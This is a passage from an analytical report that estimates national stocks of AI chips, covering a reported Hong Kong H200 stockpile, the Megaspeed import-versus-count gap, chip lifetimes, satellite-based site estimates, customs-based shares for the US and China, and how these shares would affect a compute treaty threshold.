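| Hong Kong's imports | Chips that entered Hong Kong other than in transit | Up to 600,000, plus any since sent on |
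| Mainland China's imports | Chips that Beijing let in | Perhaps 50,000, if five firms received 10,000 each |
| A survey of working data centres | Chips in use | None of the 600,000 |

Adding these rows together would count some chips three or four times. The size of the national stock depends on which territory is counted. China including Hong Kong has gained 600,000 H100e, while the mainland has gained only the chips that crossed the border. Installed capacity has hardly changed under either definition. If Beijing opened the border, the mainland's stock could jump by 600,000 H100e without any new Nvidia sales.

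The figure of 600,000 comes from anonymous sources and is hard to reconcile with an earlier official statement. In mid-July, the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had been shipped to China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). If both are right, nearly the whole stockpile arrived in less than four months, at around 160,000 chips a month.

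Shipments on that scale should be visible in other records. At Epoch AI's 2024 price range of $25,000 to $32,000 each, 600,000 H200s would be worth $15–19 billion. Hong Kong's imports of computers and parts should have risen sharply between July and November. American exports to Hong Kong should have risen too, because licensed H200s have to pass through a laboratory in the United States. If neither series shows a large increase, the stockpile is probably much smaller than Reuters' sources believe, or the chips arrived by some other route.

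Prices on the unofficial market fit the claim that few of the chips have reached the mainland. By the end of October, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. A large leak from the Hong Kong warehouses should have pushed the price down. Because of the rise, a smuggling estimate that divides a 2026 resale value by a 2025 price would count about three times too many chips.

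Chinese companies have sought hardware that requires fewer approvals. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. These orders do not establish how many cards have been delivered, and many accelerator counts would exclude the cards even after they arrived.

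### Megaspeed's imports and Nvidia's count

Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company in the American smuggling investigations, is a rare case in which outsiders can compare a company's import records with a physical count of its chips. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia had catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites.

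136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the recorded imports

These are the 111,000 H100e in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. The gap alone doesn't show where the chips went, and several explanations for it involve no crime.

Some imports may be counted twice. The count of 136,000 is based on customs records from both Malaysia and Indonesia, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a summary of Bloomberg's findings. A server that entered Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia could appear in both sets of records. The counting units may also differ. Counting 50,000 two-die Blackwells as 100,000 GPUs would produce a gap of exactly this size.

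The GPUs could also have been in a warehouse, in transit or at a site that Nvidia didn't visit. But a four-month wait before installation would explain the whole gap only if Megaspeed had imported more than a third of its chips in the four months before the count. That would have been difficult if the count took place late in 2025, because Nvidia had put the company on its "no sell" list in June. Failed chips probably explain little of the gap. If 5% of the imports replaced faulty units, they would account for 6,800 GPUs.

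Megaspeed may also have sold some of the hardware, legally or illegally. Its ordinary business is renting out computing power, including to Alibaba, but this doesn't require moving the hardware, so it can't explain why Nvidia found fewer chips than Megaspeed had imported.

Other evidence makes diversion more plausible but doesn't establish how many chips reached China. Indonesian police raided Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary in early 2026 after a request from the FBI and found empty server racks but no GPUs, according to *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026). The company may have removed the chips or never installed them.

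In November, *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by Free Malaysia Today, described Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder. Two Chinese firms had installed the chips. Their presence in Shanghai is good evidence that restricted chips reached China, but the link to Huang isn't enough to show that these chips once belonged to Megaspeed.

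Megaspeed says it conducts a "legitimate and lawful business" and that Huang left the company on August 30, 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). It has announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted GPUs, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. An audit that matched serial numbers to Nvidia's sales records could settle most of the question, particularly if an independent party did the matching. Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion as of December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*.

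The official investigations have not produced a public count, and the US *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives no number of GPUs seen or missing. It dates the American investigation to 2024. American agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed in June 2025, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

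*Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang* (2026), a statement by the country's Ministry of Home Affairs, reports that companies under investigation had bought servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia without the goods entering the Singapore market. Police were examining whether the servers had then gone somewhere else, contrary to what the companies had declared in Singapore. They couldn't answer this from Singapore's records, so they asked the United States and the destination countries for theirs.

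In February 2026, police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed offences over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information about her role in the company, and barred her from re-entering Singapore. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported by November 11, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). The United States has since put Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, on a trade blacklist, and the data-centre operator DayOne has cut ties with the unit, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). American prosecutors have also named Megaspeed in the Supermicro case.

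For now, the most defensible entry for Southeast Asia's stock is the 86,000 GPUs that Nvidia catalogued, with the other 50,000 listed separately as unlocated. Adding all 50,000 to China's stock would treat an unexplained difference between two counts as a measured shipment.

### Chips that leave the stock

Analysts commonly assume that an accelerator lasts three to six years, but Epoch AI calls the true figure controversial and doesn't subtract retired accelerators from its sales totals.

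The assumption makes little difference while sales are growing quickly. Suppose that a country buys 10,000 H100e in the first year and 3.3 times as many each year until the fifth, when it buys about 1.19 million. After that, purchases stay level. A chip with a three-year life counts in the year of purchase and the next two years. The stock would be:

| Million H100e | End of year 5 | End of year 8 | End of year 10 |
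|---|---|---|---|
| No retirements | 1.70 | 5.25 | 7.63 |
| Six-year life | 1.70 | 5.21 | 7.12 |
| Three-year life | 1.65 | 3.56 | 3.56 |

At the end of year 5, assuming that chips last three years instead of six lowers the estimated total by less than 3%, because nearly all the computing power is in recent chips. Five years after growth stops, the same assumption halves the estimate. If chips really lasted three years, an analyst who ignored retirements would by then report more than twice the true stock.

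Chip lifetime also matters more for a count of chips than for a count in H100e, because older chips are less powerful. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the number of chips in the leading systems grew 1.6-fold a year. If a country's purchases had long grown at that rate, about 24% of the chips it had ever bought would be more than three years old. If the computing power it bought had instead grown 3.3-fold a year, chips more than three years old would account for about 3% of the total computing power bought.

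A chip's useful life depends partly on where it is. The same paper found that the computing performance per watt of leading systems improved 1.34-fold a year, so an operator short of electricity could get more than four times the computing power from the same supply by replacing five-year-old hardware. Chinese operators have more reason to keep old accelerators running because they have plenty of electricity and limited access to new Nvidia chips. Applying a single lifetime to both countries could therefore understate China's stock.

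When an owner sells old chips abroad, they should be subtracted from the seller's national total and added to the buyer's. Customs data could record the trade, but the HS codes that cover accelerators don't distinguish used machines from new ones, and dividing the value of a used shipment by the price of a new GPU would give far too few chips.

Warranty replacements can cause a smaller error in the opposite direction. If a data centre imports 1,000 GPUs, scraps 30 faulty ones and imports 30 replacements, customs records show 1,030 arrivals for 1,000 working chips.

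### Counting from the site end

Instead of following chips towards a data centre, analysts can start with the building and estimate what is inside. Satellite images show chillers and cooling towers, and their size and number indicate how much heat they can remove. Nearly all the electricity that computers use becomes heat, so this gives an estimate of the power available to them:

**chips ≈ power for computing × share of racks in use ÷ power per chip**

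Estimating the number of chips at a site from its power demand requires the figure for computing equipment alone. A site's total demand is typically about 1.3 times the capacity of that equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, because cooling and other systems also use electricity. Dividing total demand by the power the computing equipment uses per chip would therefore overstate the number of chips by about 30%.

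Permits for power equipment can provide a second estimate, but they show what an operator may build or run, not what it has installed. Company announcements can also differ from installed capacity. In January 2026, satellite images suggested that xAI's Colossus 2 had 350 megawatts of cooling capacity, although the company had claimed a gigawatt (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*). The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that such images can provide independent verification, including for future AI agreements, but only alongside other methods.

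Adding up known sites doesn't produce a national total, because most chips are at other sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that its database covered 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. The database was compiled from company announcements, existing lists and web searches, and included only systems with at least 1% of the leading system's performance when they started running. When the leading system had 200,000 chips, the minimum was roughly 2,000. Coverage was better for prominent systems, including about half of those used for the 25 largest known training runs.

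The paper describes the overall distribution in its database as broadly representative, but country shares are sensitive to uneven coverage. The database records five times as much computing power in the United States as in China. If it covered 20% of American capacity but only 10% of Chinese capacity, the true ratio would be 2.5 to one.

Epoch AI's newer data-centre database concentrates on the largest sites. It counts buildings as one data centre if they share an operator or hardware owner and are near each other, usually within 10 kilometres. The database provides good evidence of how large individual sites have become, and Epoch AI finds that the record size has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The database is less useful for finding thousands of accelerators spread among ordinary data centres.

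The November 2026 study of Horinger shows how much an analyst has to infer even at a well-observed site. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the northern zone because it had too few cooling towers for dense AI servers. They estimated that the four AI buildings in the other zones could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

Epoch AI then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts" because they moved while the satellite was taking the picture. Three buildings appeared to be working, and after the adjustment for empty racks, Epoch AI put their computing equipment at 170 megawatts.

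The images can't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales, shifted by four months, to estimate which chips were available when each building opened. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, at about 1,500 watts per chip. At roughly 0.76 H100e for each 910C, the total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The high end is almost four times the low end, a wider range than in most of Epoch AI's sales estimates.

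On this estimate, Horinger would have used about 11% of the 907,000 910Cs that Epoch AI estimates Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. That share is plausible for one of China's largest AI data centres, but the check isn't independent, because the same sales estimates determined which chips the buildings were assumed to contain.

The comparison also leaves many chips unaccounted for. After a broad search, Cottier and Bye identified only two Chinese sites likely to match or exceed Horinger. One of them, described in Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, has an estimated 123,000 H100e, equivalent to about 162,000 910Cs, and "possibly" belongs to ByteDance. Together with Horinger, it would account for roughly 30% of the 910Cs sold by March, or less if some of its chips arrived later. The remaining chips must be at smaller or unidentified sites, or still waiting for installation, unless Huawei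 sold fewer than Epoch AI estimates.

The two sites are some evidence against the US Commerce Department's estimate that Huawei made only 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, since they alone would hold about 267,000 910Cs. But Huawei could have made some of those chips in 2024 or 2026, and a building with large cooling towers and half-empty racks would look much the same from above as one with full racks.

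## National estimates that combine the records

Customs data omit the accelerators that China makes for itself, and chipmakers' accounts don't show where chips end up. Epoch AI tries to fill both gaps with its AI Chip Imports explorer, which combines customs records from around the world with estimates of domestic production. Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz launched the explorer on October 27, 2026, and Epoch AI updated it on November 12.

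### How a customs-based count works

*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the explorer, points out that companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. Most of the world's supply therefore leaves through one customs territory. The method depends on this bottleneck, which lets an analyst treat later border crossings as movements of the same chips.

The HS codes still mix accelerators with ordinary computers, which distorts national shares less than totals. If 30% of every country's recorded imports were ordinary servers, removing them would leave the shares unchanged. But suppose two countries each import $10 billion of equipment from Taiwan, and accelerator systems make up 90% of the first country's imports and 60% of the second's. Dividing the trade by value would give each country half of the accelerators, when the correct split is 60 to 40. An analyst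 therefore has to remove ordinary computers from each country's figures separately, using unit values or trading partners, and any errors in this step will affect the estimated shares.

Re-exports can distort the shares much more. In a hypothetical case, Taiwan exports 1,600 GPUs: 1,000 to the United States, 500 to Mexico and 100 to Malaysia. Mexican factories build 480 of the 500 into racks for American data centres. Someone in Malaysia sends 40 on to China without declaring them.

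| Way of counting | US | Mexico | Malaysia | China | US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First destination only | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 0 | 62.5% |
| All recorded imports | 1,480 | 500 | 100 | 0 | 71.2% |
| Recorded imports minus recorded re-exports | 1,480 | 20 | 100 | 0 | 92.5% |
| Where the chips really are | 1,480 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 92.5% |

Subtracting re-exports gives the correct American share, while the first two methods are far off. It misses the 40 undeclared chips, so its estimate of Malaysia's stock is two thirds too high and its estimate of China's is zero.

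When two countries' records of the same trade conflict, the analyst also has to decide which to believe. Juniewicz found a $3.2 billion mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian records of server trade. If it consisted entirely of B200 servers, it would amount to about 145,000 H100e, or 0.7% of the roughly 22 million in the world at the end of 2025. Choosing between China's import figures and Malaysia's export figures could therefore change China's share by up to 0.7 percentage points, which is small compared with the other uncertainties about China but large for Malaysia.

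### What the explorer found

Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American lead has been growing, with an estimated 78% of the computing power added in the first half of 2026 going to the United States.

These two American figures imply a lower share for earlier years. If the 72% runs to June 2026 and total computing power grew 2.5-fold to 3.3-fold a year, then the first half of 2026 supplied 37% to 45% of all the computing power to date, and the United States had about 68% at the end of 2025. Yet 何 also reports that Epoch AI had earlier put the American share of "frontier" capacity at around 75% by that date. Both estimates can be right, because the 75% appears to describe large systems, which are more concentrated in the United States than accelerators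 in general.

China has 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only 10% of the computing power. The average chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere:

(10 ÷ 18) ÷ (90 ÷ 82) ≈ 0.51

何 attributes this to export controls and China's reliance on weaker models. ChinaTalk's counts fit that explanation. They include about 1.97 million accelerators bought legally from abroad, mostly H20s, and 1.25 million from Huawei. With Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips, the total is about 3.7 million, or 18% of the roughly 20 million that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025.

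The match is slightly less close than it looks, because the dates differ and ChinaTalk also counts about 1.2 million chips from smaller Chinese designers. Including those chips would raise China's share by number to 23%, but its share of computing power would rise by only about one percentage point because they are so weak. Parties to a treaty that counted chips would therefore end up arguing over devices that add little computing power.

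### The rest of the world

Subtracting the American and Chinese shares leaves 18% for all other countries. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart from a Japanese bank's American arm, puts their share at about half that, with under 5% for the European Union and 5% for the remaining countries. It gives the United States 75% and China 15%.

MUFG credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, and its American and Chinese shares match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, so it is probably repeating that older survey of large systems rather than giving a new estimate. Such surveys tend to miss countries whose accelerators are spread across many medium-sized data centres, but a customs-based count should include those accelerators. The difference between 10% and 18% of the end-2025 world total is about 1.8 million H100e, roughly as much as China's whole stock.

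The 18% may be too high, though, because accelerators declared on entering Southeast Asia but not on leaving would still be counted there, as in the invented Malaysian case.

### China's balance at the end of 2025

China's share can also be worked out from Epoch AI's separate estimates of what it bought, made and smuggled. Epoch AI describes nearly 300,000 H100e of alleged diversions as roughly a quarter of the computing power that China had imported legally or produced at home. That puts legal and domestic supply at about 1.2 million H100e. It also describes its median smuggling estimate of 660,000 as roughly 3% of the world's stock, which puts the world total near 22 million. So:

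**China's share = (legal and domestic supply + smuggled chips) ÷ world total**

(1.2 million + 0.66 million) ÷ 22 million ≈ 8.5%

The range in the table comes from Epoch AI's 90% interval for smuggling. The other terms are fixed at 1.2 million for legal and domestic supply and 22 million for the world, and nothing is subtracted for exports or worn-out chips.

| Smuggled, H100e | China's stock, H100e | Share of world total | Smuggled part of the stock |
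|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.49 million | 6.8% | 19% |
| 660,000 | 1.86 million | 8.5% | 35% |
| 1.6 million | 2.80 million | 12.7% | 57% |

The world total stays at 22 million in every row because Nvidia had already sold the smuggled chips, and smuggling only changes which country they are in.

Holding the other terms fixed understates the uncertainty in China's share. The "roughly 3%" is rounded, so the world total could be anywhere from 19 to 26 million, which would put the central share between 7% and 10%. Legal and domestic supply are also uncertain. ChinaTalk gives 90% ranges of 395,000–570,000 H100e for legal purchases and 560,000–1.1 million for domestic chips. If errors of this size are independent of the smuggling error, a rough combination widens China's range from 7–13% to about 6–13%. Smuggling is the main source of uncertainty at the top of the range, and domestic production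 matters nearly as much as smuggling at the bottom.

The 1.2 million figure also seems to leave out some Chinese chips. Epoch AI's ownership data cover Huawei but not Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin, Cambricon, Hygon or the smaller designers. ChinaTalk attributes about 204,000 H100e to these omitted companies. Adding them to both China's stock and the world total raises the central share to 9.3%, which closes more than half the gap with the explorer's 10%. The remaining 0.7 points could come from the explorer's later date, smuggled goods that Chinese customs recorded openly, or error, but the difference is too small to tell which.

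The national and world totals must also be for the same date. According to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), more than 60 very large sites, finished or under construction in July 2026, represented about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power. That implies a world total of about 44 million, twice the December figure. Dividing China's December stock by the July total would give about 4%, but the apparent decline would come entirely from the mismatched dates. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than the central estimate of China's total stock nine months earlier.

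### Why China's published share runs from 5% to 15%

The estimates differ mostly because people count different things. The table converts the main figures that are given as amounts into shares of a common base of 22 million H100e.

| Estimate | What it counts | H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by owner | Chips that Chinese companies bought openly | about 1.2 million | 5.5% |
| ChinaTalk, without rented capacity | Chips in China | 1.82 million | 8.3% |
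| Epoch AI, balance above | Chips in China | 1.86 million | 8.5% |
| Epoch AI, explorer | Chips in China, from 2022 into 2026 | not stated as an amount | about 10% |
| ChinaTalk, supply side | Chips in China plus capacity rented abroad | 2.84 million | 13% |
| ChinaTalk, demand side | Computing power needed to train and run China's models | about 2.8 million | 13% |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Known large systems in China | not comparable | 15% |

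The 5.5% ownership figure excludes smuggled chips, and Epoch AI thinks that most of the chips it does include are physically in China. Counting smuggled chips adds 3.0 percentage points, and counting the 1.03 million H100e that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese customers can rent abroad adds another 4.7. Together these two changes account for the whole difference between 5.5% and 13%.

That makes the midpoints easy to reconcile, but each is uncertain. The 90% range for smuggling alone is 6 points wide, and ChinaTalk's range for rented capacity, 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e, is more than 5 points wide.

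ChinaTalk and Epoch AI reach nearly the same total for chips in China partly by luck, because two differences between their estimates almost cancel. ChinaTalk's figure for legal and domestic supply is 164,000 H100e higher, mainly because it includes the smaller Chinese designers, while its smuggling figure is 208,000 H100e lower.

Grunewald more recently estimated that smuggled and rented chips provide almost half of the computing power China uses. That is also close to the 52% share given by ChinaTalk's medians, which would rise to about 55% with Epoch AI's higher smuggling figure.

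ChinaTalk's overall range, 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e, is probably wider than a true 90% range. It matches the sums of the low and high ends of its four components, which are 1.75 million and 4.8 million. Adding the ends would give a correct 90% range if all four errors always moved together. If the errors were independent, the range would be roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million.

One component may even rise as another falls. A GPU that Megaspeed imported into Malaysia may still be there, rented to a Chinese company, or it may have gone to Shanghai. Counting it in Shanghai instead of Malaysia changes the estimate of China's territorial stock, but not the estimate of the computing power available to Chinese companies. The 2.8 million total could therefore be more reliable than the 1.8 million it includes.

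### The demand-side count and an official figure

ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate, by Nick Corvino, is based on how much computing power China would need to train its AI models and serve their users, rather than on a count of chips. Corvino and the supply-side analyst worked separately and compared results only when they had finished. Both estimates came to roughly 2.8 million H100e.

This demand-side estimate is the best independent check on China's total, but it can't test the territorial stock, because a model's users can't tell whether it runs in Inner Mongolia or Johor. It should also miss idle chips. If a quarter of the accelerators in a supply-side estimate were waiting for power or a finished building, a correct demand-side figure would be a quarter lower, unless its author had allowed for them. Exact agreement between the two may therefore mean that their errors offset each other.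 ChinaTalk is confident of its answer only to within an order of magnitude, and would be "shocked" if it proved much more accurate.

China's government has published a capacity figure of its own. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites an official speech putting the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) The conversion depends on the length of those operations, which the comment doesn't give:

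- At 16 bits, where an H100 manages about 989 trillion operations per second, it is 1.6 million H100e.
- At 8 bits, where an H100 manages 1,979 trillion, it is 0.8 million H100e.

The 16-bit reading falls within the range of the balance above. The 8-bit reading is well below even legal and domestic supply, so either the speech used 16 bits or the official survey missed many chips. Nobody outside the government can audit the figure, and it is unclear whether it includes smuggled accelerators. It still deserves closer attention, because official surveyors have access to buildings that foreign analysts can see only in satellite images.

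### Errors that the estimates share

These estimates often draw on the same data, so agreement between them is weaker evidence. ChinaTalk took its numbers for foreign purchases and Huawei's output from Epoch AI's sales data, which also underlie Epoch AI's estimates of ownership shares. ChinaTalk also uses Epoch AI's world total for context.

Huawei's output is the shared input most likely to distort the estimates. If the US Commerce Department was right that Huawei made 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, rather than Epoch AI's 800,000, China would have about 400,000 fewer H100e. The balance would fall to 1.46 million, or 6.8% of a slightly smaller world total, and the ownership figure and ChinaTalk's total would also fall. The low end of the smuggling interval gives the same 6.8% share.

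Other shared errors largely cancel out when analysts compare shares. If Epoch AI assumed Nvidia prices that were 10% too high, it would count too few Nvidia chips both in China and elsewhere, and China's percentage would barely change. Epoch AI similarly notes that two companies' ranges can overlap even when their order is fairly certain, because part of each range reflects uncertainty about the total number of Nvidia chips. An error about Huawei does not cancel out in this way, because nearly all of its chips stay in China.

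The 75% and 15% shares given by Epoch AI, the Federal Reserve and MUFG all come from one measurement, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The Federal Reserve used Epoch AI's catalogue of large systems, and MUFG reprinted the resulting shares.

Customs declarations are more independent evidence because they are filed separately from Nvidia's revenue reports and don't rely on satellite images of cooling towers. But converting the declared value of a server into a number of GPUs requires an assumed price, as converting revenue does. If an analyst took both prices from the same press reports, both estimates would share any error in those prices. Quantities or weights in the customs data would provide a better test.

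### Which countries have the weakest estimates

The US estimate has the smallest relative uncertainty. The United States had about 15 million H100e (68% of 22 million) at the end of 2025. All the accelerators in Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate would together change that figure by only 4%. The main risk is miscounting equipment that passes through Mexico. Customs records from both countries can limit this error.

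The estimate of China's stock is uncertain by a factor of nearly two and may get worse. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. If so, China's share will depend increasingly on imports, licensed or smuggled. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong amount to 1.4% of the July world total, so whether "China" includes Hong Kong could affect the estimate more than how well Huawei does in a year.

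Missing chips can distort estimates for transit countries proportionally more than estimates for China. A country with 1% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025 had about 220,000 H100e. The GPUs that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed's sites amount to 111,000, which is 6% of China's central estimate but would be half of such a country's stock. This problem affects estimates for both Malaysia and Indonesia, and undeclared re-exports add to the uncertainty for Malaysia.

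Export licences for the Gulf can overstate chip stocks because they are granted before the chips are delivered. G42 is authorised to buy up to 35,000 GB300s, which could mean anywhere from zero to about 175,000 H100 equivalents delivered, depending on how many have arrived and whether a GB300 counts as one GPU or two. The same range applies to Humain's authorisation. Local import data that included quantities would quickly narrow both ranges.

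### A treaty threshold as a test

Whether errors of this size matter depends on the decision being made. For example, an agreement might count chips by location and take effect once states holding a set share of the world's AI computing power have joined. The Paris climate agreement had a similar threshold, which required countries with 55% of emissions to join.

With the threshold at 50%, the United States could bring the agreement into force alone, and all the other countries together could not do so without it. This holds on every estimate, whether the US share is 68%, 72% or 75% and whether China's is 7% or 13%.

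Now put the threshold at 80%, and suppose that only the United States and China have joined. Holding the American share at the explorer's 72%:

| Smuggled, H100e | China's share | Combined share | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 6.8% | 78.8% | No |
| 660,000 | 8.5% | 80.5% | Yes |
| 1.6 million | 12.7% | 84.7% | Yes |

China needs 8%, or 1.76 million H100e, so the agreement is in force if smugglers delivered at least 560,000. The simplified version of Epoch AI's smuggling model gives almost exactly that total if investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling. A detection rate of 20% gives about 705,000, which is enough to bring the agreement into force, while 30% gives 470,000, which is too few. Epoch AI chose its detection rate partly by analogy with tax evasion, so the agreement's legal force would depend partly on how often tax inspectors detect evasion.

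The American share matters as much. The 72% estimate includes part of 2026, while China's balance stops at the end of 2025. With a US share of 68% at that point, the two countries would together hold only 76.5% under the median smuggling estimate. They would pass 80% only if smugglers had delivered more than 1.4 million H100e. The drafters would have to specify a census date, and every government would know in advance whether an earlier or later date suited it.

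Counting by owner would give another result. At the end of 2025, the five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, and CoreWeave and xAI together owned about 6%. With the 5.5% owned by Chinese companies, the United States and China would hold at least 83%, so the agreement would be in force regardless of how many chips had been smuggled.
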